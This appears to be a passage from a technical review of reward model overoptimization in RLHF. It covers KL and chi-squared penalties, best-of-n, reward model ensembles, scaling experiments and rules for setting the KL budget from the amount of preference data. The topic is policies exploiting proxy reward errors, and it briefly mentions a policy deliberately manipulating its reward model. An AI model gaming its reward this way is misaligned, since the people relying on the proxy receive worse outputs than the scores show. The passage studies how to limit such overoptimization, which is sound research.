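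*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a related family, the Rényi divergences. The member of order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, and higher orders weigh large ratios more heavily. For a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the paper proves that a cap on any Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits how far the proxy score can rise. It proves a similar limit for best-of-$n$, which can make a response at most $n$ times as likely. These theorems limit how much the proxy score inflates but don't show that the selected responses are good. By the same reasoning as for the threshold policy, best-of-$n$ with heavy-tailed errors still selects an ordinary response when $n$ is large enough.

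Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a smaller reward model, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. They made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising their size to the power of 6, 8 or 10, which preserves their order. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and leveled off. However, every run used $\beta=1$, and for the same policy a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs may have done better partly because their penalty was stronger.

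### How the best distance changes with data

To see how sampling error and systematic error affect the best distance, consider a simple model. It is an illustration, not a law fitted to data:

$$\text{true gain} = \alpha d - \left(b+\frac{v}{n}\right)d^2$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and $n$ is the number of preference comparisons. The first term is the gain from following the proxy where it is right. The second is the damage from errors that grow with distance. In its coefficient, $v/n$ represents sampling error and $b$ represents systematic error. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling was well described by $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, not a penalty weight. Splitting $\beta$ into $b+v/n$ is an assumption, and they report that their coefficients varied less regularly with the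 amount of data than with reward model size.

Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the best distance and the gain there:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2(b+v/n)}, \qquad \text{best gain} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4(b+v/n)}$$

If $b=0$, the best distance grows in proportion to $n$, and restraint becomes unnecessary in the limit. If $b$ is positive, the best distance levels off at $\alpha/(2b)$. A developer who ignores $b$ would choose $d=\alpha n/(2v)$, which never levels off. With $\alpha=1$, $b=0.05$ and $v=100$:

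| Comparisons $n$ | Best $d$ | Best gain | $d$ if the developer ignores $b$ | Gain if the developer ignores $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2,000 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 10 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 20 | −10 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 5 | Unlimited | Falls without limit |

The best amount of restraint falls in every row, so a developer is right to relax it as data accumulate. But a developer who ignores $b$ relaxes it too fast. This developer's gain from optimization peaks at 1,000 comparisons and falls to zero at $v/n=b$, which is 2,000 comparisons here. At that point the policy has gone exactly twice as far as it should.

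Ignoring the raters' shared error does much more harm here than in estimation. In the worked example with $\tau^2=0.25$, it never raises the squared error by more than about a quarter. In this model, the loss from choosing the wrong distance is $(b+v/n)(d-d^*)^2$, and the gap between $d$ and $d^*$ keeps growing with the data. Leaving the distance unchanged as data accumulates is safer. A developer who keeps $d=3.33$ while going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 gains 2.5, which is less than the possible 3.33 but far better than the −10 that results from ignoring the shared error.

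A developer can estimate $b$ by having trusted graders score policies at several distances $d$. Plotting each gain divided by $d$ against $d$ gives a straight line with slope $-(b+v/n)$. Repeating this with a different amount of training data gives a second slope, which lets the developer solve for $b$ and $v$. If the slope is −0.15 at 1,000 comparisons and −0.075 at 4,000, then $v=100$ and $b=0.05$.

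In this model, $b$ doesn't include all systematic error. If raters' shared errors are normal, equally large everywhere and unrelated to true value, they lower $\alpha$ and leave $b$ at zero. Such errors make optimization less useful but don't call for restraint.

### Stopping rules based on the size of the error

Some rules set restraint by how wrong the proxy might be, so more data changes the restraint only if it changes that possible error. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive one such rule from geometry. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is a list of the same length, and the policy's total reward is the sum of the products of matching entries. Improving the policy means moving through the space of possible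 occupancy measures in a direction that raises this sum.

Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the true reward and the proxy reward. At first, the policy can move in the direction of the proxy reward, and any true reward less than 90 degrees away also rises. Eventually the policy reaches a limit on what is possible in its environment and has to turn. If it then moves at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy reward, its angle to the true reward could be as large as $\varphi+\theta$. Once that exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward could be falling. This happens when $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$, so the rule is to stop as soon as the proxy reward rises at less than $\sin\theta$ times its maximum possible rate. That threshold is half the maximum rate when $\theta$ is 30 degrees, and 17% of it when $\theta$ is 10 degrees.

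Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases without the rule, and in none with it. But with the rule, the policies lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They lost this much because the rule has to protect against every true reward within the angle $\theta$, and most of them would have kept rising. The tests used the correct $\theta$. If a developer underestimates it, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no early stopping.

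Laidlaw and colleagues used almost the same idea to derive their penalty from the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward. A correlation is the cosine of an angle $\theta$, so their formula $\lambda=\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sin\theta$. The main difference is that they measure the angle and the distance moved with weights that depend on how often the reference policy does each thing, so moves toward rare behavior count for more.

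The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. When both rewards are scaled to have variance 1, the remainder has variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. Changing the policy can shift any quantity's average by at most that quantity's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Subtracting the remainder's largest possible shift from the proxy gain leaves a guaranteed gain in true reward.

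When the error is unrelated to the true reward, $\lambda$ is the error's standard deviation. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 1.12 with 25 ratings per response, 0.71 with 100 and 0.51 with 2,500. It never falls below 0.5, however many ratings are collected.

This caution sacrifices some gain when the errors are harmless. With unlimited ratings and normal errors, the guaranteed gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at 0.69, when $n=9$. The actual gain is 1.33 at that point and would be 2.90 with 1,000 candidates. But the guarantee must also hold for proxies with the same correlation whose errors get much worse under optimization, and a developer can't tell from the correlation alone which kind of proxy they have. In some cases the guaranteed gain is never above zero, even though a better policy exists. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robots that choose actions using learned rewards,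 similarly derives a limit on how hard to search and a threshold for not searching at all.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. In the table, higher true reward is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
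| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the reference policy. The glucose task, in which the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, shows why the penalty should cover occupancy and not just actions. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two penalties are equivalent, and their results (16.81 and 16.94) differ by less than the variation between KL runs.

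Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by trying several values and comparing the true reward, so these results show what each penalty can achieve at its best strength. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to set the strength from an estimate of $r$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy, so it also starts from an assumption about how closely the proxy follows the true reward.

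## What happened when reward models got more data or parameters?

In the simple model of true gain, the best distance from the reference policy grows with the number of preference comparisons until systematic error stops the growth. Testing this on real reward models requires measuring the true reward at many distances, which researchers can do by using a gold reward model in place of people. Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments of this kind in 2022, and several later studies copy their design.

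### The experiment and its two curves

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. The reference policy was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad mix of instructions. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of answers and always labeled the one with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no random mistakes. They held back 10,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized against each proxy by best-of-$n$ and by reinforcement learning and tracked the gold score. They scaled that score so that the reference policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

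One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions are erratic: the best of 30,000 answers was about potholes, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's. Averaged over many questions, gold scores follow smooth curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the fitted curves are

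$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and neither $\beta$ is a penalty weight. For best-of-$n$, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance. For reinforcement learning, it is the gain at $d=1$, where the logarithm is zero. In both curves, $\beta$ measures how fast the gain per unit of distance falls as distance grows. Gao and colleagues suggest that noise in the proxy lowers $\alpha$ and that $\beta$ comes mostly from responses unlike the training data.

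The best-of-$n$ curve has stronger support than the reinforcement learning curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* chose the best-of-$n$ curve's form after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. The paper kept it because a version with a finite slope extrapolated worse and power laws needed an extra parameter.

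### Where the reinforcement learning curve peaks

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, as in the simple model. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0$, and therefore

$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, a small change in it shifts the peak substantially. The table uses $\alpha=1$ and two illustrative values of $\beta$.

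| $\beta$ | Best $d$ | KL at the best $d$ (nats) | Gain at $d=4.48$ | Gain at $d=10.31$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 10.31 | 106 | 2.46 | 3.09 |

Cutting $\beta$ by a quarter multiplies the best KL divergence by more than 5, but by only 1.78 in the best-of-$n$ formula.

Relaxing too far also loses more of the possible gain than relaxing too little. A developer who expects $\beta$ to be 0.3 when it is really 0.4 goes to $d=10.31$ and gets 38% of the best possible gain. One who makes the opposite mistake stops at $d=4.48$ and gets 80%.

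### Larger reward models

In the first sweep, Gao and colleagues kept the 90,000 training comparisons and the 1.2-billion-parameter policy fixed and changed only the size of the reward model. Larger reward models led to less overoptimization. For both methods, $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. They could use the same $\alpha$ for every size in reinforcement learning, so the best distance in the formula above depends only on $\beta$. The policy therefore needs less restraint when the reward model is larger, even with no new labels.

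Most of this is probably due to lower capacity error, since every proxy was smaller than the gold model it imitated. But sampling error may have fallen too. Larger reward models generally improved faster with more data, which suggests that they also learn more from a given number of labels.

### More preference comparisons

In the second sweep, the reward model had 12 million parameters and the amount of data varied. More data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ varied irregularly with data, the experiment gives some evidence of which way the best distance moves but little evidence of how fast. Aouad and colleagues later used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and found a regular law for how the peak true reward grows with data.

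Large reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones, roughly 2,000, to do clearly better than chance. Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be specific to their setup.

The threshold may exist because a reward model needs a minimum number of training steps, regardless of the data. An experiment tested this by comparing more passes over the same labels with training on more labels. The losses below are on held-out comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

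| Training data | Passes | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

The second and third rows involve the same number of training steps. Extra passes over the same comparisons didn't change the gold score after optimization, while new comparisons raised it substantially. The reward model lacked information about the gold model's preferences, and training longer on the same labels didn't add any.

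### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In this setup, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's faults sooner, and the same KL budget suited both. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, though, and warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model could break the pattern.

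They ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In a separate test, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, they added penalties of various strengths. The gold score in that test depended only on the KL divergence a run had reached, whatever the penalty's strength, so a penalty did nothing that stopping early couldn't do.

At the same KL divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalized runs but equal gold scores, so the gap between the two scores was larger. A commenter on first author Leo Gao's forum post about the paper pointed out that this can't hold for every proxy. If the reward model were large enough and had enough data to match the gold model closely, a better trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence would also be a better trade-off for the gold score. The finding that penalties are no better than early stopping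 may therefore depend on how poor the proxy is.

In the replies to leogao, the research team explains that it warned about training settings because the result appeared in other environments but not with some other settings. The team's reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, also discourages large changes from one update to the next. This slows the growth of the KL divergence, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat restrained.

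### New labels between rounds

Developers can also spend labels in batches: optimize for a while, collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning curve predicts if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and distances add up. Each of $k$ rounds covers a distance $d/k$ and gains $(d/k)\big(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k)\big)$, which adds up to

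$$R = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With $k$ rounds, the total reward is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single round. The best total distance is $k$ times as large, because each round can go as far as its own peak. The improvement comes from reducing the errors that grow with distance. New rounds don't restore the part of $\alpha$ lost to noise.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't hold for unlimited rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a simulation with a gold reward model, found that overoptimization diminished from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. The most robust procedure was to restart each round from the original policy, and distances then don't add up as the formula assumes.

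### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as the well-known direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy serves as its own reward model. A response's implied score is a penalty weight, also called $\beta$, times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty weights. As a stand-in for true reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one from the dataset.

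Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference policy at the same penalty weight and overoptimized almost at once. The largest model was more robust, and with one method, IPO, it showed little or no overoptimization. This is compatible with the policy-size result of Gao and colleagues, despite the apparent difference, because in direct alignment a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were more robust in both studies.

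With weak penalties, performance peaked after about a quarter of the data, or 23,000 comparisons, and then declined. In a single pass through the data, every new comparison adds information and also moves the policy further from where it started, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from that of more optimization. The decline therefore doesn't mean that the remaining labels made the proxy worse.

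The problem arises partly because the labels leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B, and another prefers B to A. As long as the probabilities of A and B change by the same factor, the DPO loss is the same whether the policy splits the probability evenly between them or gives nearly all of it to a third answer that nobody has rated. Rafailov and colleagues found in a small artificial problem that all three methods shift probability to unrated answers.

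They also fitted the reinforcement learning curve to their win rates. Its typical error was half that of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. A curve quadratic in $d$, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The best distance is exponential in $\alpha/\beta$ under the reinforcement learning curve but proportional to it under the curve quadratic in $d$. A developer who extrapolates the best distance to a better reward model could therefore get very different answers depending on which of these two curves they use.

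### Noisy labels and ensembles

People often disagree about which response is better, but the exact labels in the original experiment don't reflect this. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The full dataset had comparisons for 46,000 prompts, and in half of the experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random.

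They reproduced the trends for both data and reward model size. Under best-of-$n$, they had difficulty seeing any overoptimization without flipped labels, even at $n=12{,}500$ (8.4 nats), but saw it plainly with flipped labels. The optimal amount of restraint can therefore differ considerably for the same number of comparisons, depending on how noisy they are.

To prevent overoptimization, they trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting points and data orders, and penalized responses on which the models disagreed. One method uses the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. Under best-of-$n$, both methods prevented overoptimization with and without flipped labels, while the plain average still overoptimized when some labels were flipped. With 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the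 final gold score by about 30% without flipped labels and about 75% with them. These figures compare scores at the largest $n$, where the gold score for single reward models had already fallen from its peak, so choosing a smaller $n$ would also have achieved part of the gain.

In reinforcement learning with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which lowered performance considerably. With either cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered performance. The best penalty weight can therefore be 20 times smaller without any new data, if something else keeps the policy away from the proxy's errors. But disagreement among the five models doesn't reveal errors that they all share.

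### Exceptions to the trend

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, varied the amount of data more closely, training 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 comparisons. They trained with and without 25% flipped labels and repeated each run with four random seeds. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and computed the true reward of best-of-$n$. The rise and then fall in true reward was more apparent with less data and with noisy labels.

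Some runs didn't fit this pattern. In a few, the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was $n=1$, the reference policy itself. In others, including one group trained on 80,000 noisy comparisons, the true reward fell or stayed flat and then rose at large $n$. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy trained on more data may show its errors sooner, but they leave the question open. This would be odd, because more data raised gold scores in the other experiments. The results at least show that two reward models trained in the same way can need different amounts of restraint.

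### Is a more accurate reward model safer to optimize?

Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal held-out loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through more data or more parameters. They compared losses with gold scores at $n=1{,}000$ and found weak evidence for this. If held-out loss predicted how far a policy could safely be optimized against a reward model, developers could relax restraint as that loss improved.

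Later evidence mostly counts against using held-out loss to predict how well a reward model will work in optimization. Coste and colleagues trained five otherwise identical reward models for an ensemble. Optimizing against the one with the highest held-out loss didn't lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against others with lower losses did. For models of a given size, Rafailov and colleagues saw no relationship between how accurately the model predicted preferences and how well its policy performed. Held-out loss may distinguish a good reward model from one that barely beats chance, but it doesn't show which of several similar models is better.

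A reward model can be much more accurate than another and still produce a worse policy if the two were trained with different methods. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that judge which of two stories is better. The judges had 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. At every size, judges that wrote out their reasoning first agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the direct judges produced better policies.

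With the trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating on the gold judge's scale peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained judge of the same size, which was much less accurate, the policy's rating was 542 at that step. The more accurate judge was still the better choice for a developer who stopped at the right time, but it was worse for one who ran the full schedule.

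Increasing a judge's size improved the policy more reliably than increasing its accuracy. Larger direct judges produced better policies even after the judges exceeded the policy's 4 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues trained the direct and reasoning judges differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the gap between them. The rankings depend on the gold judge, and a smaller test with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

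### How the studies found the best amount of restraint

These experiments support the claim that the best amount of restraint on the policy usually falls as reward models get more data or parameters. They don't test whether developers relax it too far, because none of them used a rule that sets restraint based on the number of comparisons. Instead, Gao and colleagues traced each curve past its peak, Rafailov and colleagues tried seven penalty weights, and Coste and colleagues reported, for each method, the penalty with the best final gold score.

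Khalaf and colleagues go furthest toward a procedure, which also needs true rewards. Let $r(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at proxy rank $u$. The response that best-of-$n$ selects has a rank with density $nu^{n-1}$, so the expected true reward stops rising when

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

In their toy example, $r(u)$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, which peaks at a rank of about 0.92 and falls to zero at a rank of 1. The expected true reward is then proportional to $n/\big((n+12)(n+13)\big)$, which is highest at both $n=12$ and $n=13$.

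The method relies on a theorem that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. As stated, the theorem is too broad, because true reward rises, falls and rises again in the earlier example with rare glitches. The theorem holds if $r(u)$ changes direction at most once. The number of comparisons does not appear in the equation, so more data changes the best $n$ only by changing $r(u)$. A developer who retrains the reward model therefore has to measure $r(u)$ again with new trusted labels.

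## How fast should the KL budget grow with preference data?

A developer knows how many comparisons a reward model was trained on, so a rule that sets restraint from that number would be convenient. Aouad and colleagues derive one in which the KL budget grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons. Other theorists have worked out how fast a penalty should shrink with more data, and their rate at first appears much faster.

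### A model of selection

In a simple model, each response in a long list has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, which represents how well labels carry over between prompts. If $p=0.1$, a tenth of the responses that people have compared are candidates for any new prompt.

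People compare $M$ pairs, chosen before anyone knows the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy picks a candidate without knowing anything about rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The optimized policy can use all the labels but can move only $K$ nats from the reference policy. Its gain, meaning its expected true reward minus $\mu$, satisfies

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

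The proof derives two separate ceilings, one from the KL budget and one from the labels.

For the KL ceiling, take any quantity $f$. Its average under the optimized policy is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the reference policy. Let $f$ be $t$ times the chosen response's reward above $\mu$, for some positive $t$. Under the reference policy that reward is normal, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

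$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This step doesn't use the labels, so the upper bound applies even to a policy chosen with access to every true reward.

The data ceiling arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average are candidates for the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at $\mu$. The policy therefore can't beat someone who knows the exact rewards of the labeled candidates and picks the best. Nearly the same calculation as before shows that the expected maximum of about $2pM$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean. Both ceilings also hold for noisy labels, because neither derivation depends on label accuracy.

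Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that gets close to these ceilings. They pick about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about $e^K$ of the ranked responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one. With a large enough KL budget, its gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(p\sqrt{2M})}$. If the labels are noisy, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won, and the loss from misranking vanishes as $M$ grows.

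With $p=0.1$, the two results give these budgets:

| Comparisons $M$ | Largest useful budget under the ceiling (nats) | Largest useful budget in the construction (nats) | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 1.5 | $3.26\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 2.6 | $3.90\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 3.8 | $4.45\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.2 | 5.0 | $4.94\sigma$ |

Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows like $\log(pM)$, the rate in the second column. Ten times as much data therefore raises the budget by $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats. For best-of-$n$, whose divergence is about $\log n-1$, that means ten times as many candidates. The construction guarantees a use for only half of the increase, about 1.15 nats. The theory therefore shows that the budget should grow logarithmically, but it determines the rate only to within a factor of two and hardly constrains the budget's absolute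 size. At 1,000 comparisons the two columns differ by almost four nats, and nobody knows $p$ for a real chatbot.

### Wasted or harmful?

Aouad and colleagues say that a budget that grows more slowly than the rule misses improvements and one that grows faster risks overoptimization. Their theorem supports only the first claim. The proxy in their construction is each response's expected reward given the labels, so raising $K$ can't lower the expected true reward of a policy that maximizes the proxy. In this model, $\log M$ marks where more budget stops helping, and a developer who set no limit would lose nothing.

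The case for treating $\log M$ as a cap must therefore rest on the behavior of real reward models, which give confident scores to responses that their training data barely cover.

### The experiments

The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. The proxies started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each, and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased $M$ from 600 (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000 prompts) by adding prompts, so the results don't measure the effect of collecting more comparisons per prompt.

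For testing, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any $n$ they tried. They fitted $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ to this peak gain, using ten proxies in each setting. The fits explained between 95% and 99% of the variation, compared with about 75% for curves based on $\sqrt M$ and about half for straight lines in $M$. The results hardly changed when they replaced best-of-$n$ with the exact KL-penalized policy, which they approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses.

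The data separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from plain $\log M$ much less clearly. Statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies with clean labels. They did not distinguish the two forms for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy in any setting, or for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels under reweighting. The forms are hard to separate because $\sqrt{\log M}$ is almost a straight line in $\log M$ between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a largest gap of about 4% of the total rise.

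The square root comes from the normal distribution's tail. If true rewards had an exponential upper tail, the best of $N$ would grow like $\log N$ instead. Aouad and colleagues examined gold scores on four prompts and found that all four distributions were not quite normal and tended to have a longer lower tail, so the fit doesn't seem to depend on exact normality.

The trend held with noisy labels, 33.6% of which were reversed, but the fits were looser, at 95% to 96% compared with 97% to 99% for clean labels. With the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than its square root. Aouad and colleagues suspect that the predicted law holds for noisy labels only once there are enough of them for the noise to average out. They did not try noisy labels with the 4-billion-parameter proxy.

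These fits are good evidence that more comparisons bring slowly diminishing gains. They are weaker evidence for the budget rule, because they describe the peak gain, not the divergence at which it occurs. Finding each peak also required the gold score. The experiment did not include a test of a policy trained with $K$ set from $M$ in advance.

Aouad and colleagues' comparison also left out any curve that levels off. In the simple model of true gain used earlier, the peak gain with $M$ comparisons is $\alpha^2/\big(4(b+v/M)\big)$. This levels off as $M$ grows if the systematic error $b$ is positive. If $b$ is zero, it is a straight line in $M$, which these results contradict. The labels came from the same gold model that graded the policies, so only capacity error could have caused the gain to level off in this way.

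### Penalties that shrink with the data

A separate line of theory starts from the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, modify direct preference optimization by adding a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. Let $\varepsilon^2$ again be the reward model's mean squared error and $C$ the average likelihood ratio of the policy that the developer hopes to match. Leaving out constants, the regret is at most

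$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}\;+\;\beta C\;+\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

The middle term is the loss from holding the policy back, and the last is the loss from letting it exploit the reward model's errors. They balance at $\beta=\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C}$. If the reward model can represent the true reward, $\varepsilon^2$ falls like $1/M$, so the best $\beta$ falls like $1/\sqrt M$. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the best $\beta$ by a factor of about 3.2. A developer who doesn't know $C$ can still scale $\beta$ like $1/\sqrt M$ and get a somewhat weaker guarantee.

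The formula gives a rate but not a usable setting. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and $\varepsilon^2$ also contains the logarithm of the number of policies the model could represent. That logarithm grows roughly with the number of parameters, so the bound implies more restraint for larger models at a given $M$. Gao and colleagues found the opposite for larger reward models, probably because their larger models also had less capacity error, which the bound assumes to be zero.

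A KL penalty alone can't safely shrink this fast. Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with an example, described here for 1,000 comparisons. A safe response is worth 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each appear on average once in 2,000 draws. Everything else is worth 0. About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in any comparison, and the reward model may then mistake the worthless one for the good one. If it does, a KL-penalized policy produces the worthless rare response 20% of the time at $\beta=0.09$, 50% at $\beta=0.072$ and 81% at $\beta=0.06$.

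The tipping point is at $\beta=1/(2\log M)$, which falls only to 0.054 when the example has 10,000 comparisons. The rare responses become rarer as $M$ grows, so increasing $M$ changes the problem rather than just giving the same system more data. With the chi-squared penalty at $\beta=1/\sqrt M$, the worthless response gets at most roughly 3% of the output.

In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the chi-squared version and ordinary direct preference optimization did about equally well with $\beta=0.05$ and one pass over the data. At $\beta=0.005$, the chi-squared version won 51% of comparisons with a baseline, and the ordinary version won 15%. This supports the claim that the chi-squared penalty tolerates small $\beta$, but it doesn't support the $1/\sqrt M$ rate, because the test didn't vary the amount of data.

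*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gets a related guarantee from an ensemble. The number of comparisons the guarantee needs grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses, which is far too many for a language model. The paper also keeps $\beta$ fixed, so it gives no rule for changing the penalty.

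### When the penalty is part of the goal

Some results seem to favor keeping $\beta$ fixed as data grow. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how many labels a developer needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value of true reward minus $\beta$ times KL. For small $\epsilon$, the number is proportional to $1/(\beta\epsilon)$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ without a penalty. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, these are 1,000 and 10,000, before constant factors. The penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the scores, so a score error of size $\delta$ lowers that value by about $\delta^2/\beta$ rather than $\delta$.

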